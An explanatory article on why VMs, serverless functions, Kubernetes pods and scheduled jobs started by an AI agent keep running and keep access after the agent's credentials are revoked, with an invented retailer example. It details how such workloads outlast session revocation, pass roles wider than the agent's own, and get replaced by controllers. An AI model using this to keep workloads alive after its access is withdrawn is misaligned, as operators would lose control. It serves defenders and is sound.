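# Cloud workloads that keep running after an AI agent's credentials are revoked

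## What does it mean for a workload to run under its own identity?

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out computers over the internet. Once a customer opens an account, people or programs acting for the customer can ask the provider to start a machine, store a file or run a piece of code every hour. AI agents, which are programs in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, can make the same requests. An agent with access to a cloud account can start virtual machines (rented computers that share physical hardware with others), serverless functions (pieces of code that the provider runs on demand), containers (packaged programs that run isolated from their neighbours), build jobs and scheduled tasks.

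After an administrator revokes an AI agent's key, a machine the agent started may still be running and reading the customer's files the next day. This is expected behavior, because clouds keep the identity that starts a program separate from the identity the program runs under, so revoking the agent's access leaves the program's access in place.

### Credentials, roles and workload identities

A credential is secret data that proves to a service who sent a request. Programs mostly use keys, while people mostly use passwords. The simplest kind of key on AWS is a long-term access key, which works until someone deactivates it. AWS then refuses requests from programs that use the key, but an administrator can reactivate it.

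A role is a set of permissions that a person, program or service can take on for a limited time. According to AWS's *IAM roles* (IAM is Identity and Access Management, the AWS service for identities and permissions), a role belongs to no one person and has no password or long-term key. Its trust policy lists who may take on the role, and its permissions policy lists what the holder may do. A trust policy can name people, other roles, or an AWS service that runs customers' code, such as EC2 for virtual machines or Lambda for functions.

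Whoever takes on a role receives temporary credentials. According to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*, these last from a few minutes to several hours, after which AWS rejects them. The holder can get a new set, even before the old one expires, as long as the holder still has permission to request it. The expiry of one set therefore doesn't limit how long the holder keeps access.

According to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*, nobody can revoke temporary credentials once AWS has issued them; they stay valid until they expire. But AWS evaluates the permissions behind them at each use, so an administrator can make them useless by denying those permissions. In session revocation, the administrator has the platform refuse all temporary credentials issued for a role before a given time, without deleting the role. "Revoking an agent's credential" may mean this,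 deactivating an access key, or deleting the agent's account. These measures limit what a credential can do but don't shut down any machine.

A workload is a program running on compute that the agent started: a machine, function, container, build job or scheduled task. A platform can give a workload its own identity, called a workload identity. Microsoft defines this as an identity that a customer assigns to a piece of software so that the software can authenticate to other services, and warns that the industry uses the term inconsistently. One of Microsoft's examples is an AWS role that lets a virtual machine read from a storage bucket. On Kubernetes (a system that runs containers across a group of machines called a cluster) and on Google Cloud, the usual form is a service account, an identity meant for programs.

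Platforms encourage this arrangement for good security reasons. AWS's *WKLD.01 Use IAM roles for compute environment permissions* advises customers to assign roles directly to virtual machines, containers and functions wherever the service supports it, so that nobody has to store a long-term key that could leak. An agent that follows this advice will also assign roles directly to workloads.

### From a tool call to a running machine

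An agent reaches the cloud much as other software does. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, treats an agent that contacts outside services as a client application. Its tools are often wrappers around a service's existing programming interface, each with a description of what the tool does and which inputs it takes. A launch goes roughly as follows:

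1. The model selects a tool for starting machines and fills in the inputs: the size of the machine, the program to run, and often the role that the machine should have.
2. The tool sends the request to the cloud, signed with the launching credential, which is the key or token the agent uses to start a workload.
3. The cloud checks the signature and checks whether the holder of that credential may do what the request asks.
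4. The cloud starts the machine and, where the customer keeps an event log (the platform's record of who made which management request and when), enters the request there.

After step 4, the launching credential is no longer needed. The cloud checked it to decide whether to allow a request, and the machine can keep running without another one.

The agent may not hold the credential that launches the workload. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside services. The agent signs in to a separate server that offers the tools, and that server makes its own authenticated request to the platform behind it. South reports that, as of October 2025, MCP had not fully standardised this second sign-in, and many servers relied on custom arrangements. Revoking the agent's sign-in to the tool server may therefore not revoke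 the credential that started the workload.

### What revocation reaches

If the program on the new machine has to read files from the customer's storage, it must sign its requests with credentials. AWS's *IAM roles for Amazon EC2* describes two ways to supply them.

The customer or the agent can copy an existing credential onto the machine. AWS points out that it is hard to distribute keys securely to every machine, especially those AWS creates automatically on the customer's behalf, and that the customer has to update each copy whenever the key changes. This last drawback helps an administrator who is trying to cut an agent off, because any copy of the agent's key stops working when the administrator deactivates the original.

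The customer can instead give the machine its own identity by assigning it a role. Programs on the machine then sign their requests with temporary credentials for that role, which AWS replaces automatically. These requests don't use the agent's key, so the programs keep their access when an administrator deactivates the key. Setting a short maximum session length on the role doesn't cut off access either, because AWS doesn't apply that limit to the credentials it supplies to EC2 machines.

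Whether a workload runs under its own identity depends on the credential the program actually uses. A machine may have a role while the program on it signs requests with a copied key, and an investigator who looks only at the machine's settings would miss that. An investigator could also wrongly conclude that a machine without an assigned role has no identity. AWS automatically gives each EC2 machine an "instance identity role", which the customer's permission policies do not govern. Only a few AWS services accept this role, so a program cannot use it to read the customer's storage. But one of those services, Systems Manager, can use it to recognise the machine and, under a particular default configuration, pass the machine an ordinary role.

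One weakness of copied keys is that deactivation is reversible. AWS's *What can I do if I notice unauthorized activity* tells customers with an exposed key to create a replacement, deactivate the original without deleting it, and check that their applications still work. If something breaks, they may temporarily reactivate the original. Every copy that an agent left on a machine would then work again until the key was deactivated.

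Under both arrangements the program itself keeps running. A workload whose copied key no longer works can still compute, keep the data it has already fetched, contact any website that does not require the key, and add to the bill. AWS's instructions for a compromised account treat deactivating the exposed key and deleting unrecognised resources in every AWS region as separate steps. When AWS finds a customer's key in public, it automatically attaches a policy to the key that blocks certain actions which could lead to unauthorised new resources or access to data. It does this without fully disabling the key, to avoid disrupting the customer's production systems, and any machine an intruder has already started also keeps running.

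### An example: 10:00 to 10:40

We can compare the platforms using an invented example. A retailer asks an agent to modernise the way it handles order data. For simplicity, we treat the agent's access to the company's AWS account, Kubernetes cluster, GitHub repository and old Linux server as a single credential. The company gives the agent this credential at 10:00, then cancels the project and revokes the credential everywhere at 10:40. Nobody has stolen the credential, and the agent has worked as intended. In those forty minutes, the agent has started five things.

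At 10:06 the agent starts a virtual machine that processes ten years of old orders. At 10:13 it creates a function that collects new orders at the start of every hour. The function's schedule is a trigger, a stored rule that starts a workload later without anyone logging in. At 10:20 the agent creates a Kubernetes Deployment for a sales dashboard. A Deployment is a standing instruction to keep a certain number of copies of a program running. Each copy runs in a pod, a group of one or more containers that Kubernetes manages as a unit. At 10:27 the agent adds a nightly job to GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated work on code, to rebuild the dashboard. At 10:34 it adds a line to the old server's cron table, the list of commands and times that Unix-like systems use for scheduling, so that the server copies its log files to the cloud each evening.

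| Started | Workload | Identity it uses | State at 10:40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:06 | Virtual machine | The role assigned to the machine | Running |
| 10:13 | Function on an hourly timetable | The role assigned to the function | Waiting for 11:00 |
| 10:20 | Kubernetes Deployment | The service account of its pods | Running |
| 10:27 | Scheduled build workflow | A token that GitHub creates for each job | Waiting for 02:00 |
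| 10:34 | Cron entry on an existing server | The server's local user account, plus any cloud credential that account can read | Waiting for 23:00 |

Three of the five are not running when the credentials are revoked, so an administrator who lists active programs at 10:41 will see the machine and the dashboard and may conclude there is nothing else.

The identities also differ in kind. Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* describes a service account as a non-human account with a distinct identity inside the cluster, a description that doesn't cover access to AWS. GitHub creates a new token at the start of each job. The token belongs to an app that GitHub installs on the repository when the customer turns on Actions, and its permissions are limited to that repository, so a workflow that has to change something in the cloud needs another identity there. The cron entry is the hardest to classify. It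 runs as a user on the old server, and its requests to the cloud may use either the server's role or a key file that the agent left on the disk. The entry has an identity separate from the agent's if it uses the role, but only a copied key if it uses the file.

### The problem in research on agent authorization

In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue more generally that the effect of revocation depends on how far an operation has progressed. Revoking an agent's access to a data source prevents it from reading data it has not yet read, but does not control what happens to copies it has already stored. Revoking the agent's credential does not cancel a request it has already submitted to a service, and preventing the request's effect requires the cooperation of the service carrying it out. Information that has reached a recipient cannot be recalled.

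The worked examples are purchases and emails. An agent orders an item, the connection times out, and the company revokes the agent's permission. The revocation blocks a second attempt, but the first order may already have gone through, and the company can find out only by asking the shop.

Starting a machine is only partly like this. By 10:40 in the example, all five requests have succeeded, so there is no pending request left to cancel. Two of the results, the virtual machine and the dashboard, keep making their own requests under identities that the platform still considers valid. They are more like another case that Zhou and Zhang raise, in which one agent delegates work to a second agent, which carries on after the first has changed its plan. The waiting function, workflow and cron entry better fit the survey's description of delayed effects, since the agent arranged each future run and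 the company can still prevent it.

Zhou and Zhang propose that tools come with "effect contracts", which describe what each operation may access, send or change. They observe that a tool's interface may not show that a call schedules an action for later. A contract for the 10:13 request would have to describe the function's creation and every later run. They also suggest working out what revocation can guarantee for each service, because only some services can cancel a submitted request or report its status. Both proposals are directions for research, and the survey does not test them on cloud compute.

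South comes closer to the operator's situation in a passage on retiring agents. South argues that, as well as revoking a retired agent's current credentials, the organisation should delete the agent's identity from its central directory, have that deletion spread to every connected system, and transfer or decommission any "stateful resources" the agent owns. Deleting the agent's identity would not by itself remove the machine's role, the function's role or the pods' service account, because those are separate identities. Only the requirement about resources covers the five workloads, and the retailer would first need a list of them to meet it.

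## Why do virtual machines and serverless functions keep their access?

The agent chose the roles for the retailer's order-processing machine and hourly function. AWS checks the agent's credential when the agent makes that choice, and from then on checks only the role.

### Passing a role to a machine

At 10:06 the agent asks AWS to start a machine, and its request names the role that the machine should have. AWS calls this passing a role. The agent needs permission to start machines, and it also needs a permission named PassRole for the role in question. Once the agent has signed the request with the launching credential, the launch goes through these stages:

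1. AWS checks whether the holder of that credential may start machines and may pass the named role.
2. EC2 starts the machine and takes on the role, provided that the role's trust policy lists EC2.
3. AWS supplies the machine with temporary credentials for the role and replaces them before they expire.

AWS explains that for most services, the caller passes the role only once, during setup, not each time the service takes on the role. Revoking the agent's key at 10:40 therefore doesn't stop the machine from getting new credentials that afternoon.

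The PassRole permission exists because a role can have more permissions than the person who hands it out. AWS gives the example of Alice, who has no access to the S3 storage service. If Alice is allowed to pass a role that has access, the service that receives the role can work with S3 on her behalf. In most cases, AWS recommends against granting PassRole for every role in an account, and an administrator can restrict it to a list of approved roles.

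An agent's workloads can have access that the agent itself lacked, so the agent's permissions can mislead someone who is assessing what it left behind after revocation. Suppose the retailer's agent could not open the payment records but could pass the machine a role that can. The machine may then be reading those records after 10:40.

CloudTrail, the AWS event log, also has no entry for the handover itself, because PassRole is a permission and not a request. The role appears in the entry for the request that created the resource. For the retailer's function, that is the 10:13 entry for CreateFunction.

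### How the machine renews its credentials

Programs on an EC2 machine get credentials from the instance metadata service, a local web address that provides information about the machine. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* says that new credentials for the machine's role become available at least five minutes before the old ones expire. AWS's command-line tool and programming libraries fetch credentials automatically, so programmers rarely have to think about this.

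Each set of credentials seems to last about six hours. *Containing Compromised EC2 Credentials Without (Hopefully) Breaking Things* (Mogull, 2023), written for the cloud security company FireMon, gives that as the usual default, and *Exploring AWS IAM role & instance profile quirks*, an undated article from the security company Uptycs, reports the same figure. If the retailer's machine received its first set at 10:06, that set expires at about 16:06, and AWS has the next one ready by about 16:01.

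The machine can renew its credentials any number of times, so it keeps its access as long as it runs with the role attached and the role keeps its permissions.

A copy of the credentials doesn't last nearly as long. Mogull describes an intruder who gets into a machine, copies the role's credentials and uses them elsewhere. That copy stops working at 16:06 unless the intruder can get back into the machine for the next set. Session revocation works much better against this kind of theft than against a machine that an agent has left running.

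### A function and its timetable

When the agent created the function at 10:13, it also passed the function a role, which AWS calls an execution role. According to AWS's *Defining Lambda function permissions with an execution role*, the Lambda service automatically takes on this role whenever the function is invoked, and the role's trust policy must list Lambda. The function needs no credentials between runs.

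In an AWS forward access session, a service makes follow-up requests with the permissions of whoever called it. AWS lists Lambda as not supporting these sessions. The retailer's function reads data with the permissions of its execution role, whoever starts it.

The hourly schedule has its own identity. AWS's *Invoke a Lambda function on a schedule* describes EventBridge Scheduler, a service that stores schedules and starts workloads at the set times. Each schedule has an execution role that gives the Scheduler permission to start the function. AWS can create this role automatically if a person sets up the schedule in the web console, but an agent using the API has to name an existing role.

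Other triggers can work the same way, including EventBridge, which starts workloads in response to events such as a message from another application. AWS's *Amazon EventBridge expands IAM execution role support to all targets* (2025) announced that EventBridge can take on an execution role for every kind of target, including Lambda functions.

The 11:00 run therefore uses two roles and doesn't involve the agent. The Scheduler takes on the schedule's role to start the function, and Lambda takes on the function's role so that the function can read the orders. If an administrator blocks only the function's role, the function still starts every hour and adds a little to the bill, but it can't read anything. Blocking only the schedule's role stops the hourly runs, but anyone else with permission to invoke the function can still run it with full access to the orders.

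### Two revocations at 10:40

The retailer's administrator could deactivate the agent's access key or revoke the sessions of the roles that the machine and the function use, but these measures have different effects.

Deactivating the key changes nothing for either workload, because neither of them uses it.

When an administrator revokes a role's sessions, AWS attaches a policy that denies every action to anyone who took on the role before the request, according to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*. The policy also covers about 30 seconds after the request, to catch sessions that begin before it has reached every region. Later sessions are unaffected. AWS designed the measure for people who have to sign in again, and for stolen credentials whose thief cannot sign in again. A machine with an attached role gets new credentials automatically, so it regains access once it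 receives a set issued after those 30 seconds.

The table below shows the effects of both measures through the day. It assumes that the machine received six-hour credentials at 10:06, that its program keeps trying after AWS refuses a request, and that nobody ran the function before 10:40.

| Time | If the administrator deactivates the agent's key | If the administrator revokes the sessions of both roles |
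|---|---|---|
| 10:41 | The machine reads order files as before | AWS refuses the machine's requests, but its program still runs |
| 11:00 | The function runs and collects new orders | The function runs and collects new orders, because Lambda takes on the role after the cut-off |
| About 16:00 | The machine receives new credentials | The machine receives new credentials, and AWS accepts its requests again |
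| 10:40 next day | Both workloads have access | Both workloads have access |

Session revocation therefore blocks the machine's access for a little over five hours and doesn't affect the function's. An administrator who tests the machine at 10:45 will see its requests refused and may reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the problem is solved.

If the agent had tested its new function at 10:30, a run at 11:00 might fail even though the function still has access. AWS notes that Lambda reuses a function's running environment for later calls while the environment is still available, so the 11:00 run could start with credentials from before the cut-off. A later run in a fresh environment could still succeed, so one failed run is not good evidence that the function has lost its access.

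The policy that revokes sessions checks when a credential was issued, and only temporary credentials have a time of issue. AWS says the policy doesn't affect requests signed with a user's long-term key. If the agent had copied its own long-term key onto the machine, revoking the role's sessions wouldn't stop the copy from working, but deactivating the key would. An administrator who doesn't know which credential a program uses has to revoke the sessions and deactivate the key, and even then the machine regains access through its role at about 16:00.

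The agent's credential may also come from a role, particularly if the agent runs on AWS. Revoking that role's sessions forces the agent to obtain new credentials but doesn't affect a machine with a different role. If the agent passed its own role to the machine, the revocation interrupts both, and both can resume unless the administrator also stops the agent from taking on the role.

### Blocking a role for good

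To block the machine permanently, the administrator can attach a deny-all policy with no time condition to its role. According to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*, this blocks both existing and future credentials. The change may take a few minutes to take effect.

The policy has to deny access explicitly. Deleting the role's permissions may not remove all its access, because some AWS resources have their own policies. For example, a storage bucket's policy can let a role read the bucket, and that access continues unless another policy explicitly denies it.

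Mogull calls the deny-all policy the easiest and fastest way to contain stolen credentials, but also a quick way to break whatever legitimately uses the role. This is a serious drawback when workloads share a role, and AWS lets any number of machines use the same one. If the agent gave its machine a role that the retailer's web shop already used to read orders, a deny-all policy would take the shop down too. Revoking sessions also cuts off other machines with the role, but only until they next renew their credentials, which could be hours later.

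AWS offers narrower conditions that let a policy deny a single named session of a role. For a virtual machine, the session's name is the machine's identifier, which stays the same when AWS renews the credentials. A policy that denies this session therefore still works after 16:00 and doesn't affect other machines with the same role.

Another condition, which checks a session's source identity, would block an agent that moved from role to role but not the machine. A source identity is a label that someone can attach to an AWS session when taking on a role. Nobody can change the label afterwards, and it carries over when the holder uses the session to take on a second role. An administrator could label all of an agent's sessions and later deny every request that has the label. The machine's requests would not have it, because EC2 took on the machine's role itself, without using the agent's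 session.

### Reboots, restarts and changes of role

The metadata service supplies the machine's credentials, so what happens to the machine affects how long a revocation lasts. Most of the evidence comes from tests by Mogull and Uptycs.

Mogull wanted to lock out an intruder without interrupting a legitimate program. He used a small program by Will Bengtson that tried to connect to storage and reported whether its credentials were valid. When Mogull revoked the sessions of the program's role, the program failed and did not recover, because the metadata service kept handing out the revoked credentials until they expired. He then gave the machine a new role and blocked the old one. The program still failed because Boto, the AWS library for Python, held the old credentials in memory and doesn't look for new ones until 15 minutes before the old ones expire.

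Mogull did not want these outages. For someone trying to cut off an agent's machine, the same results mean that the block works immediately but then ends without anyone lifting it.

Mogull's own solution was to refuse requests that didn't come from the company's private network on AWS. The program on the machine kept working and the intruder's copy failed. This doesn't help against a workload that an agent left behind, because the workload is already inside the network.

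In one test, Uptycs replaced a machine's role, but the machine still had the old role's credentials after a reboot. According to Uptycs, stopping the machine and starting it again does produce new credentials, as does attaching a new instance profile, the container through which AWS connects a role to a machine.

A reboot doesn't shorten the retailer's five-hour block, but stopping and starting the machine would end it early. If a technician stops the machine at noon to copy its disk and then starts it again, the machine receives credentials issued after the cut-off, and the program can read orders four hours sooner than it otherwise would. Revoking the sessions again after the machine starts would block the program until the next renewal.

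Removing a machine's role does not end its access immediately. AWS recommends replacing the instance profile rather than removing the role from it, because the removal may not take effect for up to an hour. In Uptycs' tests, a machine kept using its old role's credentials for 54 minutes after Uptycs put a different role in its profile, even though the AWS console showed the new role within seconds. When Uptycs removed the role without replacing it, the machine could keep using the old credentials for up to six hours.

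The one-hour and six-hour figures are hard to reconcile. Mogull also describes the emptied profile, but he got the example from a researcher at Uptycs, so his account doesn't independently confirm the six-hour figure. Anyone who needs to be sure that a machine has lost its access should plan for six hours, or check the credentials on the machine rather than in the console.

Mogull adds that revoking a role's sessions works permanently once the role has been removed from the profile, because the metadata service can no longer obtain new credentials. An administrator who does both can cut off the machine without permanently blocking the role, although other machines with that role still lose access until they renew their credentials.

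### Service accounts on Google Cloud

On Google Cloud, a virtual machine's identity is the service account attached to it. Programs on the machine get credentials for that account, so they too run without the credential used to launch the machine. A machine can have only one attached service account, but many machines can share the same one.

If an agent starts a machine with Google's command-line tool or web console without specifying an account, Google Cloud attaches the default service account of the project, which is Google's unit for grouping a customer's resources. In some organisations, this account automatically gets broad editing rights over the whole project. Google strongly recommends turning off this automatic grant, which is off by default for organisations created after 3 May 2024. In an older organisation, an agent that doesn't specify an account may get a machine that can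 change most things in the project.

In Google Cloud, an administrator can cut such a machine off more decisively by disabling the service account it uses. Google Cloud's *Disable and enable service accounts* explains that programs using the account then lose their access to resources. According to Google Cloud's reference entry for the disabling request, the change is immediate, Google rejects access tokens it issued earlier, and requests for new ones fail. The machine therefore loses access even if its token hasn't expired, and it can't regain access by renewing the token.

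Session revocation on AWS rejects only older credentials and leaves the role working, whereas disabling a service account disables the identity itself. The closest AWS equivalent is the deny-all policy, because both cut off every machine that uses the identity at once. If the service account is the project's default, that could be most of the project's machines.

Disabling an account is easy to reverse. Google advises customers to disable an account before deleting it, then wait at least 24 hours and watch for anything that breaks. If a colleague notices a failure during that time and re-enables the account, Google accepts the existing tokens again, and the agent's machine regains its access along with everything else that uses the account.

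An agent can request a group of machines of a certain size, maintained by a controller, a platform component that replaces machines or containers when they disappear. Disabling the identity of the machines in a group doesn't stop the platform from starting more of them, because the controller uses a different identity. On Google Cloud, the controller uses an account that Google owns, and Google warns that the groups stop working if a customer removes the account's permission to create machines. On AWS, the equivalent is Auto Scaling, which acts under a role that AWS creates for it. An agent that creates an Auto Scaling group without naming this role doesn't need permission to pass it, and AWS doesn't let customers revoke the role's sessions.

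### Managed identities on Azure

Azure's equivalent is the managed identity, which a customer assigns to a resource such as a virtual machine. Microsoft's *How to use managed identities for Azure resources on an Azure VM* explains that any code on the machine can request tokens for any managed identity available there. The tokens represent the managed identity, which has its own entry in the customer's directory, rather than the person or agent that started the machine. Microsoft's *Managed identities for Azure resources frequently asked questions* describes the machine as the identity's security boundary. Azure does not distinguish between a program the retailer wanted on the machine and one the agent added.

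Azure may take longer than Google Cloud to act on a change to the identity. Microsoft's *Understanding Azure MSI (Managed Service Identity) tokens & caching*, an older, archived article, describes a test on App Service, which hosts web applications. The tester added a managed identity to a group and asked for a new token, but Azure returned the earlier token, which did not include the group, even after the application restarted. A request for access to a different resource produced a token that did include it. The article concluded that Azure stored each token for roughly its whole lifetime, about eight hours at the time, and that customers could not force a refresh.

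The test involved adding a permission, but removing one should involve the same delay if the service that receives the token relies on the groups listed in it. An administrator who removes an agent's machine from a group at 10:40 might then have to wait until the evening for the change to reach the machine. The eight-hour figure is old and may no longer be accurate.

The test did not cover disabling the identity completely, which is a separate step. It is safest to assume that tokens issued before the change may still work until they expire, and to test the identity against each service that matters. Stopping the machine removes any tokens its programs hold in memory, but not copies they have sent elsewhere.

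### Is this a flaw?

Some database systems handle revocation differently. Suppose an administrator lets Bea read a table and grant that permission to others, and Bea grants it to Carl. If the administrator later revokes Bea's permission, a cascading revocation also removes Carl's, while a non-cascading one leaves Carl's in place. Revoking an agent's credential on AWS doesn't cascade to the agent's workloads, which looks like a weakness compared with cascading revocation in a database.

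The comparison is not exact. Carl's permission comes from Bea's, so the database has a chain of grants to follow. The machine's role gets its permissions from whoever wrote the role's policy, and the agent only chose which machine would have the role. That is why Alice can pass on access to storage that she has never had. Removing everything that derives from the agent's permissions would therefore leave the role's permissions in place. To cascade the revocation, AWS would have to trace who launched what.

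Clouds also have a good reason not to revoke a workload's access when the person or agent that deployed it loses theirs. Google Cloud's *Change the attached service account* explains that service accounts are for workloads that need to act without a user's involvement. A company's checkout system has to keep working after the employee who deployed it resigns and the company closes their account. If closing the account also revoked the checkout system's access, every resignation could cause an outage. Companies would probably respond by leaving former employees' accounts open, which would be a worse security problem than workloads keeping their access.

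The argument is weaker for an agent. When an employee deploys a checkout system, the employee and usually everyone else expect it to last. An agent may start a machine as one step in a task, possibly without anyone else knowing. After the retailer cancels its project at 10:40, no one at the company wants the order-processing machine. The platform can't tell that machine apart from the checkout system, because both are machines with valid roles.

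Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, argue against both always leaving a worker program running and always deleting it. In their example, a worker runs under two separate sources of authority, and work under one of them puts a message in a queue. The operator then cancels that work, revokes its token and sees that the local process has ended, but the worker can still act on the queued message. Deleting the worker would prevent this, but it would also destroy the work that the other source still authorizes.

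They propose recording, for each piece of work, which combinations of authority are enough to justify it. When an operator withdraws one source, the work may continue only if it switches explicitly to a combination that doesn't include that source. Suppose a manager in the retailer's accounts department had approved the hourly function for the department's own use at 10:30. The function could then switch to that second justification and keep running after 10:40. The virtual machine, which only the agent's project justified, would have to stop.

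In Zhu and Wang's tests, withdrawing authority at its source was not enough. When the system only cancelled the work, or only stopped issuing new authority, a service still accepted an action that the agent had scheduled earlier. The services rejected the action only when the system had also set up a barrier at each of them. In the retailer's case, the barrier would have to be in place at Lambda or at the order storage before 11:00.

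The tests produced all 17 expected outcomes, but they ran without real cloud providers. The proposal also depends on a complete record of the work that each source of authority supports, and on services that can refuse late requests. AWS provides part of this. A customer can deny a role or a single session, and the event log shows which credential created each machine and function. The log doesn't show whether anyone other than the agent still wants the machine.

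## What keeps a Kubernetes pod running, and what ends its access?

The agent started the retailer's virtual machine itself, but the company's Kubernetes cluster started the programs behind the sales dashboard. The agent had stored an instruction in the cluster at 10:20, and the cluster has kept the programs running since then.

Kubernetes manages a cluster's machines, called nodes, through a central service called the API server. Each pod runs on one node and belongs to a namespace, which is a named section of the cluster. Each pod also runs under a service account from its own namespace. The instruction the agent stored is a Deployment, which we assume specifies three pods of the dashboard in a namespace named "sales".

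### From the agent's request to a running pod

After the agent sends its request, the cluster goes through these steps:

1. The API server identifies the agent from its credential, checks that the agent may create Deployments in the sales namespace, and stores the Deployment.
2. The Deployment controller creates a ReplicaSet, an object that records how many pods should exist and holds a template for making them.
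3. The ReplicaSet controller creates three pods from the template.
4. For each new pod, the API server checks that the pod's service account exists and adds a storage volume for a token. If the template doesn't name an account, the API server assigns the namespace's account named "default".
5. The kubelet, a program that runs on every node, obtains a token for the pod, puts it in the volume and starts the containers.

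The agent's credential matters only in step 1. In step 3 the controller sends the requests, and the sample events in Kubernetes' *ReplicaSet* list the controller as the creator of each pod. An investigator who searches for pods that the agent created will therefore find none and has to search for the Deployment instead.

In step 5 the kubelet requests the token with its own credentials, according to Kubernetes' *KEP-1205*, the design proposal for these tokens. A token lasts one hour by default, and Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts* explains that the kubelet renews it before it expires. The dashboard's first tokens expire at about 11:20, but by then the pods have new ones. The kubelet keeps renewing the tokens for as long as the pods exist.

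The dashboard can keep running after its original pods are gone, because a ReplicaSet replaces any pod that someone deletes or that ends for another reason, such as a node failure or a kernel upgrade. If the retailer's technicians shut down a node for maintenance on Saturday, the ReplicaSet creates new dashboard pods for the remaining nodes, each with its own token.

### Creating pods gives access to other accounts

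On AWS, the agent needed the PassRole permission to give its machine a role. Kubernetes has no equivalent permission for service accounts. According to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, a pod can run as any service account in its namespace, so anyone allowed to create pods there, directly or through a Deployment, effectively has the access of every service account in that namespace.

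Suppose the sales namespace also contains a service account for the retailer's billing program, and this account can read customer records in another namespace. The agent has no permission to read those records, but it can create a Deployment whose template names the billing account, and the resulting pods can read the records before and after 10:40. To find out what the dashboard can reach, an operator has to look up the account named in its template and that account's permissions.

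Pods can also mount the namespace's Secrets, which are objects for storing passwords, keys and similar data. A program that has read a database password from a Secret can use that password until someone changes it, whatever happens to the pod's service account.

For these reasons, Kubernetes advises treating boundaries within a namespace as weak and putting resources that need different levels of trust in different namespaces. If the retailer had given the agent an empty namespace, the agent could have chosen only the default account or any account it had permission to create. The default account has almost no permissions unless an administrator adds some.

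A separate permission lets its holder request tokens for existing service accounts without creating a pod. If the agent had this permission, it may have obtained tokens that it could use from outside the cluster and that are not necessarily tied to a pod.

### Pod-bound tokens and Secret tokens

The token in a dashboard pod is a signed document containing an expiry time and the names and unique IDs of the service account and the pod. When a program presents it, the API server checks the signature, the expiry time, and whether the pod and the account still exist with the same IDs. A replacement pod has a new ID, so a token copied from a deleted pod doesn't work again when the replacement starts.

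The API server refuses a pod's token as soon as the pod no longer exists. If something delays the pod's removal, the API server refuses the token starting 60 seconds after the deletion time recorded on the pod.

Before version 1.22, Kubernetes gave pods a token stored in a Secret. These tokens don't expire and aren't tied to a particular pod. Kubernetes' *Hardening Guide* notes that they stay valid until someone deletes the service account, and that any user who can read Secrets in the namespace can read them. Deleting the Secret also invalidates the token, but deleting the pods that use it does not.

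Current versions of Kubernetes no longer create Secret tokens automatically, but users can still create them by hand. If the agent made one at 10:25 so that a reporting tool outside the cluster could read the dashboard's status, the tool would keep its access even after the retailer had removed every dashboard pod. Kubernetes's cleaner for unused Secret tokens would never remove this one, because it applies only to tokens that Kubernetes generated automatically. It marks those as invalid after a year without use and deletes them after another unused year.

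An operator cannot revoke a single pod-bound token, because Kubernetes keeps no central record of the short-lived tokens it has issued. To invalidate a token, the operator can delete the pod it is bound to, or delete and recreate the service account. The new account has the same name but a different ID, so the API server rejects every token issued for the old one.

### What each action stops

The table shows the usual result of five actions the retailer's operator might take. In the last column, "cloud credentials" means temporary keys that a pod has obtained from a cloud provider.

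| Action | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Revoke the agent's access to the cluster | New requests from the agent | The Deployment, its pods, the renewal of their tokens and the replacement of lost pods |
| (b) Delete the service account | Use of the account's tokens at the API server, and the creation of new pods under the account | Containers that are already running, with any passwords and cloud credentials they hold |
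| (c) Delete one pod | That pod's containers and its token | The Deployment, which soon has a replacement pod with a new token |
| (d) Delete the Deployment | The ReplicaSet, the pods and their tokens | The service account, its permissions and any Secret tokens |
| (e) Delete the namespace | Everything in the namespace, including service accounts, Secrets and other teams' programs | Objects elsewhere in the cluster, and cloud credentials already issued |

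Revoking the agent's access may be difficult. Kubernetes keeps no list of human users and relies on outside systems or certificates to identify them. If the agent uses a client certificate, nobody can revoke that certificate individually. It works until it expires, unless the retailer replaces the authority that issued all the cluster's certificates, which can disrupt the whole cluster. An operator can instead remove the permissions attached to the agent's name, but this fails if the certificate places the agent in the administrator group "system:masters", whose members bypass all permission checks.

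Permissions can also remain after a user is deleted, and Kubernetes warns that someone who creates a new user with the same name inherits them. If the retailer deletes the agent's account in its staff directory but leaves the permissions in the cluster, a new agent with the same name could receive them next year.

**Deleting the service account** probably doesn't stop the dashboard. Kubernetes checks that the account exists when it creates a pod, and the documentation describes no step that shuts down pods already running under it. The dashboard's containers should keep running, although the API server refuses their requests. If one of the three pods later fails, the ReplicaSet can't replace it, because the new pod would fail the account check. The dashboard would shrink as pods failed, which could take weeks.

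The default account is an exception because Kubernetes replaces it with a new one of the same name if someone deletes it. The dashboard's old tokens stop working, but the kubelet requests new tokens by account name, so the pods should regain access at the next renewal. The same should happen when an operator deletes and re-creates any other account while its pods are running. Session revocation on AWS similarly blocked the retailer's virtual machine only until it received new credentials.

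Deleting one pod is the action most likely to mislead an operator. The pod disappears, but its replacement has a different name, so someone who checks only for the old name will conclude that the deletion worked. An operator can also isolate a pod for investigation by changing the labels that connect it to its ReplicaSet, but the ReplicaSet then creates another pod to restore the count, leaving four dashboard pods in the cluster. The detached pod has no owner, so deleting the Deployment later should not remove it.

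**Deleting the Deployment** removes its pods by default, because Kubernetes records which object owns which. Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection* describes two ways of doing this. In background deletion, the default, the cluster removes the Deployment at once and its ReplicaSet and pods afterwards, so the pods may still be shutting down when the Deployment is no longer listed. In foreground deletion, the Deployment stays visible until the cluster has deleted the dependent objects it knows about, which makes it easier for an operator to confirm that everything has gone.

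Deletion can also leave the dependent objects in place, which Kubernetes' *Deployments* suggests for re-creating a Deployment without an interruption. If someone uses this option on the dashboard, the ReplicaSet remains and should go on replacing pods, even though no Deployment appears in the list. Scripts that delete objects through the API should specify which deletion behavior to use.

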